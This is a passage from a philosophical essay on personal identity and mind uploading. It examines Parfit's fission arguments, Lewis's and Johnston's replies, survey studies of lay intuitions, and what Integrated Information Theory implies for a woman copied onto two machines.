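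These later stories are weaker evidence about permanent fission, because each ends with one man arriving back on Earth with both items. They are more like Parfit's exam, in which a divided mind reunites. Some participants were also confused, since 19% of those who read about a single traveller in the final experiment placed him on both planets, although a maid had gone to fetch the other item.

Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 people to imagine an accident that would split them into two, with each successor inheriting different features. Participants divided compensation money or judged inheritance claims. Most relied on memory, personality and psychology, but many said they would be both successors.

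De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, doubt that these answers reveal a belief that identity can branch. When they described a copy made while the original stayed alive, without describing the copy's point of view, 87% of participants said that only the original was them and 13% said both were. In another experiment's scenario, scientists killed the original and later revived it, and the share of participants choosing the copy fell from 32% to 16% after the revival. These participants seem to have treated the original and the copy as rivals, as Nozick's theory would predict.

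In a true fission, however, 62% still said that both successors were Derek. When De Freitas and Rips instead asked who could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57% said both. The drop is small for a question that should make people think hard about what their answer implies.

De Freitas and Rips also asked participants to imagine being in two houses at once. Only 26% reported imagining two consciousnesses, while the rest imagined one that flipped between the houses, saw them side by side or combined the scenes. De Freitas and Rips take this as evidence that people cannot really represent themselves as two. But none of the ways to keep identity consistent implies that anyone would see both houses at once. Each successor would see one, so difficulty imagining both views together is no reason to deny that one person could continue as two.

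The wording of the questions matters too. *One—But Not the Same* points out that "same person" need not express numerical identity, although using one pronoun for a man throughout his life does commit us to it. This helps explain why 88% of those who read the double version in Weaver and Turri's final experiment could agree that "the same person" fetched both items. It does less to explain the answer that Derek hugged both women, which uses one name twice. Even that answer doesn't show that people reject transitivity, since Lewis could say that two people shared the name, and Sider could say that Derek was going to hug each of them.

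Surveys cannot settle whether the woman survives, but they are relevant when philosophers appeal to what we all believe. Parfit said he wanted to find the criteria "that we actually use". The fission results count against "neither" as the ordinary answer, which is the answer that both the no-branching clause and Nozick's rule for ties require. Weaver and Turri did not test what people would say if the two travellers developed different beliefs and memories, as the woman's uploads soon would.

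## Whether survival requires identity

Even if the no-branching clause is right, and the woman ceases to exist when the staff start both machines, she may not have reason to fear the procedure as she would fear death. Parfit accepted that neither product of a division would be the original person, but he thought the original person would lose nothing important. By "what matters in survival" he meant whatever gives us a reason for special concern about our own future, pleasant or not. Most people assume we have that reason simply because the future will be ours.

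### Parfit's argument

Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, compares a Single Case, in which surgeons transplant one half of his brain and destroy the other, with a Double Case, in which they transplant both. His argument runs as follows:

1. He would survive the Single Case, so his relation to the person who wakes up contains what matters.
2. In the Double Case, he has that same relation to each of the two people who wake up.
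3. Whether a relation contains what matters depends on the relation itself, and not on whether he also has it to someone else. A second success therefore cannot turn the first into a failure.
4. So his relation to each person in the Double Case contains what matters.
5. He cannot be identical to both of them, because they are two people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other.
6. Therefore, identity is not what matters.

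The obvious objection is that Parfit himself is missing from the Double Case. He replies with a story about a community where every birth produces twins and a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage. Parents there believe that having a twin is very important. When triplets are born, none of them has a twin, but only because each has two siblings, and no parent should think this a disaster. Similarly, Parfit thinks the only reason we can't call either product of his division "him" is that there are two of them. His 1971 paper compares someone who regards division as death to someone who refuses a drug that would double their years of life. In a division the extra years are lived at the same time, but they are still extra years of life.

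Rejecting step 3 leads to odd advice when a procedure is risky. Suppose a single upload would be the woman, and each of the clinic's machines has an independent 60% chance of starting. If the staff try only one machine, she has a 60% chance of surviving. If they try both, the chance that at least one starts is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, but the chance that exactly one starts is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If identity is what matters and the no-branching clause is right, she should ask the staff to use only one machine. Hardly anyone would choose a greater risk of having no successor to avoid having two.

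The argument applies to uploads only if a single upload would preserve what matters. Someone who thinks a person needs the same brain to survive will deny that, and Parfit has a separate argument against this view. He imagines that all his brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill him, and that surgeons can replace them with healthy replicas. In Case One they perform a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of his brain and inserting the replicas. In Case Two they remove his whole brain before inserting any replicas. If survival requires the same brain, Parfit lives through Case One and dies in Case Two, although the same new cells end up in the same places. He thinks the order of removing and inserting cannot matter in itself, so if his ceasing to exist consists only in that difference, it doesn't matter either.

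If survival does not require identity, the dispute between Weber and the defenders of scan-and-copy may not settle which procedure the woman should choose. Weber could be right that gradual replacement preserves identity and that copying does not, and she might still have no good reason to pay extra for the gradual procedure.

### Lewis and the wrong person

Lewis thought that Parfit's view of what matters was compatible with common sense. He held that two people share the stages before a fission, so he could say that two stages are psychologically continuous exactly when they belong to the same person. Continuity and identity could then both be what matters.

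Parfit replies in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that on this account someone survives, but it may be the wrong person. Suppose the staff switch off the left machine for good after an hour, while the right machine runs for forty years. Call the person who includes the left-hand stages Lefty, and the person who includes the right-hand stages Righty. In the taxi, Lefty's present stage is continuous with stages that will exist forty years later, so if continuity is what matters in survival, Lefty has it. But those later stages belong to Righty, and Lefty lasts only an hour after the fission.

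Lewis's account guarantees the first of these claims but not the second:

- If two stages are continuous with each other, there is some person to whom both belong.
- If a stage is continuous with one of a person's stages, it belongs to that person.

Parfit argues that Lewis needed the second claim, because people want to survive themselves and not merely to share a past with a survivor.

Lewis later replied that Lefty could not have had that wish in the taxi, because the stage he shared with Righty could not want something for Lefty alone. If they knew about the fission, the most ordinary wish open to them was a plural one, either the weak wish that at least one of them should survive or the strong wish that both should. Lewis thinks we should attribute the weak wish to them, because if they had the strong one, even Righty would not have got what he wanted, and it seems clear that he did.

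This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means that Lefty's weak wish comes true through somebody else's long life. If we allow that a person can have what matters in this way, we have accepted most of what Parfit wanted to show.

### Johnston's defence of identity

Mark Johnston defends the importance of identity without appealing to shared stages. Garrett (2004), in *Johnston on Fission*, quotes him agreeing with Parfit about the fission case. Johnston would not make "a significant sacrifice" to ensure that only one of his transplanted hemispheres proved viable, even though he believes he would definitely survive only in that case.

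However, Johnston thinks this tells us little about ordinary life. When we care about our own future, we presuppose that there will be a definite answer about who we are, and that only one future person will continue our mental life. In his view, fission violates both presuppositions, and caring about both products is then "a reasonable extension of self-concern in a bizarre case". When nobody divides, identity can still matter as it always has.

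Garrett objects that having a single continuer may merely happen to accompany self-concern in a world without fission. Johnston gives no argument that it is a condition of such concern. Garrett also doubts that fission leaves identity indefinite. When identity is indefinite, something normally present is usually missing, but in fission everything is present twice.

Uploading creates a further difficulty for Johnston, because copying might stop being bizarre. Suppose an upload's employer makes a working copy of it most Fridays. The upload would then need extended concern for most of its plans. If extended concern served it well enough, it would be hard to say what identity added in the occasional week without a copy.

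Parfit and Johnston disagree about whether identity can matter if it just consists in other facts, such as physical and psychological continuity. Parfit argues that in that case only those other facts can matter. Johnston holds that the other facts can matter because they add up to identity, even if they would be trivial by themselves. He adds that if everything consists in facts about fundamental particles, Parfit's reasoning implies that nothing matters at all.

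Parfit replies that he has a closer relation in mind. If we knew about all the continuities and understood the concept of a person, we could work out who was who, whereas we could not work out every fact about someone from the movements of their particles and an understanding of our concepts. This answers the objection about particles, but it will not persuade anyone who holds the simple view, on which identity does not consist in other facts.

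### Subjects that last for a moment

Parfit and Johnston both assume that the woman would exist tomorrow if she stayed away from the clinic. But on Galen Strawson's view, a subject would not outlast her next dreamless sleep, and under empty individualism no subject lasts longer than a single time step.

A proponent of IIT who wants to avoid empty individualism could say that each of us is a long series of subjects. This is hard to reconcile with Tononi and Boly's claim that "we genuinely exist as intrinsic entities", because an intrinsic entity is a complex with its cause–effect structure in its current state, and a series of subjects stretching over eighty years is not a complex. They say that bodies, apples and planets exist only for an observer, and the same would seem to be true of a lasting person. They do allow that causal processes can "stream together" well, much as the parts of an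 ordinary object hold together, and a human life might be such a process.

Together, these statements commit IIT's proponents to the view that subjects are momentary and that nothing longer-lasting genuinely exists in their sense. They can still say that people last in a looser sense. Parfit points out that nations exist, though not separately from their citizens and territory, and someone could say the same of a person and a series of experiences.

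If the woman is only her present experience, copying can hardly harm her. At 30 milliseconds each, about 33 subjects come and go in her brain every second. The subject that exists when the scan begins would end almost at once even without the scan, and the procedure affects only which subjects come next.

The same reasoning would apply if the staff destroyed her brain and never started an upload. No existing subject would lose anything it was otherwise going to have. A defender of momentary subjects could still object that killing prevents good later experiences or hurts the people left behind, but not that it deprives the victim of a future.

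Tononi and Boly do not write as though they accept this. They imagine falling into a dreamless sleep that never ends, and remark that it would be "little consolation" that a friend could still see the body on the bed. This ordinary fear of death makes sense only if whoever falls asleep has a stake in waking up.

Prudence would also need a new basis. The present subject will no longer exist by the time of a dentist's appointment, so it cannot book one to spare itself toothache. One possible basis is Parfit's view that psychological connections are what matter. In his reply to Lewis, Parfit adds that these connections weaken over time, so it need not be irrational to care less about a distant future in which fewer of our present hopes and loves will survive.

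In the earlier example, the woman has 980 direct links to each upload. Suppose she has only 300 to herself at ninety. If her concern were proportional to the number of links, she would care about three times as much about either upload tomorrow as about herself in old age. Parfit thinks that saving for old age would still be in her self-interest, because every part of a life counts equally toward self-interest. But he doubts that rational people must always be guided by self-interest.

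Prudence might also rest on plain benevolence. Toothache is bad for whoever has it, which is a reason to prevent it. That reason applies equally to a stranger's toothache, but the woman is far better placed to look after the subjects who will follow in her own brain, so her prudence would resemble a parent's care for a child.

Benevolence raises a problem about sacrifice, however. Johnston argues that "personites", which are like persons but shorter-lived, do not exist, because otherwise they would have the same moral status as persons, which he considers untenable. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, replies that a plausible ethics is possible even if they do have that status. If the woman spends a painful month recovering from surgery so that she can walk easily for the next ten years, we would ordinarily say that she is compensated later. But if each subject lasts 30 milliseconds,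 the subjects who were in pain never benefit. IIT's proponents cannot avoid this problem by denying that short-lived subjects exist, since they hold that nothing else exists as fully.

### What she should expect

Most people anticipate their own future experiences, and a parent's care for a child does not include this anticipation. Parfit observes that he might care about his child's pain more than his own but could not fearfully anticipate it. The night before the scan, the woman may want to know what to anticipate.

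Suppose she learns that the left upload will have an hour of severe pain tomorrow and that the right upload will have none. To avoid an hour like that herself, she would pay up to £1,000. If she considers only her own interests and treats risks in proportion, what she would pay to protect the left upload depends on what she expects:

| What she expects | Most she would pay |
|---|---|
| To live both lives | £1,000 |
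| To live one of them, with a probability of one half for each | £500 |
| To live neither | Nothing |
| There is no fact about what to expect | No definite amount |

"To live both lives" could mean having a single experience that includes both, such as seeing the room from the left and from the right at once. Exclusion rules this out, because two unconnected machines are two complexes. Tononi and Boly also find it inconceivable that one person could have the left side of an experience while someone else has the right side.

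Alternatively, she might expect each life separately. The exam that Parfit imagined in 1971 shows why this is hard to picture. While his mind is divided, he should expect in each stream that he will suddenly seem to remember working out two calculations, because the streams are about to join and a later experience will draw on both. The uploads never join, so she can imagine the left upload's day and then the right upload's day, but no later experience will combine them. Exclusion neither counts against nor supports expecting both lives in this separate sense.

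A probability of one half may look like the natural compromise. Let P(L) be the probability that she will be the left upload, and P(R) the probability that she will be the right one. The uploads are equally good successors, so:

P(L) = P(R)

But this equation is also true if both probabilities are 0, because she will be neither, or if both are 1, because she will be each of them in the sense that Sider describes. To get one half, we need to add:

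P(L) + P(R) = 1

We have to assume that she will be exactly one of them, which fits some versions of the simple view. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity*, a dissertation from 2001, argues that what matters is continuing to be conscious or recovering consciousness, and that this requires identity. If a further fact makes her one of the uploads, there is a real fact she doesn't know, and one half is a sensible guess at the probability that she will be either one.

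The exclusion postulate implies that there are two subjects, but it gives no probability that an earlier subject will become either of them. Nothing in IIT connects Φ with the chance that a particular earlier person will have an experience. A rule that divided the probability in proportion to Φ, giving an upload with a richer experience a larger share, would have to be added to the theory.

Even a rule of equal shares is unclear when there are more than two copies. Suppose the staff start both machines at noon and copy the right-hand upload onto a third machine at 1 pm. If we divide the probability equally at each fission, the left upload gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. If we divide it equally among the uploads that exist at 2 pm, each gets one third. Both calculations count three uploads at 2 pm, so we cannot use the count to choose between them.

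A probability of one half makes sense for one kind of uncertainty. If both uploads wake with their cameras off, neither will know which machine it is in, and each could reasonably put the chance that it is in the left one at one half. This uncertainty arises after the copying, and it concerns where a subject is, not whether the woman has survived. It would arise even if the right-hand machine matched the left by coincidence and had no connection with the woman.

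Parfit thinks that asking whether we can expect to feel a later person's pain cannot settle whether that person will be us, because it is the same question in other words. Once we know about the brain, the psychology and the causes, he thinks there may be nothing left to find out. He suspects that the special, self-interested kind of anticipation rests partly on an illusion about what we are, and that it might weaken if we gave up the illusion.

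Otsuka (2016) separates anticipation from identity differently. He argues that you have good reason to anticipate the experiences of a successor after fission but not those of a replica. In fission you become somebody else, through what he calls a "substantial change", whereas a replica merely replaces you. If we apply this to uploads, the woman should probably not anticipate the experiences of either copy made from a destructive scan, because both are replicas. If engineers divided an upload's machine in half, the upload would have a better case for anticipating the experiences of both halves.

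The woman can decide what to pay without resolving this dispute. Suppose she accepts that her relation to a single upload would contain everything that normally gives her a reason to avoid tomorrow's pain. Step 3 of Parfit's argument then implies that she has the same reason to protect the left upload when there is also a right one. She should therefore be willing to pay the full £1,000, even if there is no fact about whether the pain will be hers.

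### Whether IIT needs a supplement

A proponent of IIT could use Parfit's view to argue that the theory is complete. On this argument, a theory of experience need not explain which subjects make up one person, just as a theory of wood need not explain when a repaired ship is still the same ship.

Parfit distinguishes questions about reality from questions about words. He imagines a strange creature that wriggles vigorously after an injury. Even if we knew everything about its behaviour and physiology, he thinks, whether it was in great pain or felt nothing could not be a merely verbal question. By contrast, someone who knows that they will be seasick on a ferry and asks whether seasickness counts as "pain" is asking only about a word. Parfit thinks questions about personal identity are also merely verbal once we know the other facts. If he is right, IIT addresses the question about reality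 and leaves out only how we describe people.

This is a reasonable defence, but it means that IIT alone does not settle several questions that depend on persons. Suppose that the woman borrowed £1,000 from her sister on Sunday and promised to repay it. Both uploads seem to remember borrowing the money. IIT implies that two subjects could repay it, but does not determine whether either of them owes it. People could reach a sensible arrangement without settling the identity question, perhaps by making the uploads jointly liable for a single repayment. Punishment is harder to share. If the woman's fraud carried a two-year sentence, a court would have to decide whether both uploads should serve two years, and counting subjects would not help it decide.

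The defence also leaves self-concern unexplained. IIT could help a doctor find out whether a patient will be in pain during an operation. But the patient could not work out from IIT whether to be afraid, unless we add that the person on the operating table will be the patient, or will be related to the patient in whatever way matters instead of identity.

Tononi and Boly cannot easily use this defence, because they draw conclusions about persons. They describe someone who weighs two job offers and accepts one, and they argue that the person, not the person's neurons, causes the decision. In their analysis, the decisive reason belongs to one state of the main complex and the decision to a later state. If each state is a separate subject, the subject who had the reason never made the decision. The reason could still have caused the decision, so the causal part of their claim is unaffected.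 But they also say that people who make self-changing choices become "responsible not only for what I do, but also for who I become". The "I" has to refer to both the subject who chooses and the subjects who live with the result.

They could keep this claim without relying on identity if they followed Parfit and allowed responsibility to pass to every suitable successor. Both uploads would then be responsible for the woman's fraud, although neither might be her. They would still have to say which causal connections carry responsibility, and that account would supplement IIT even if it were not a theory of identity. Alternatively, they could restrict IIT to experience and give up the conclusions about responsibility. A researcher who wants only to detect consciousness in unresponsive patients would lose nothing by this.
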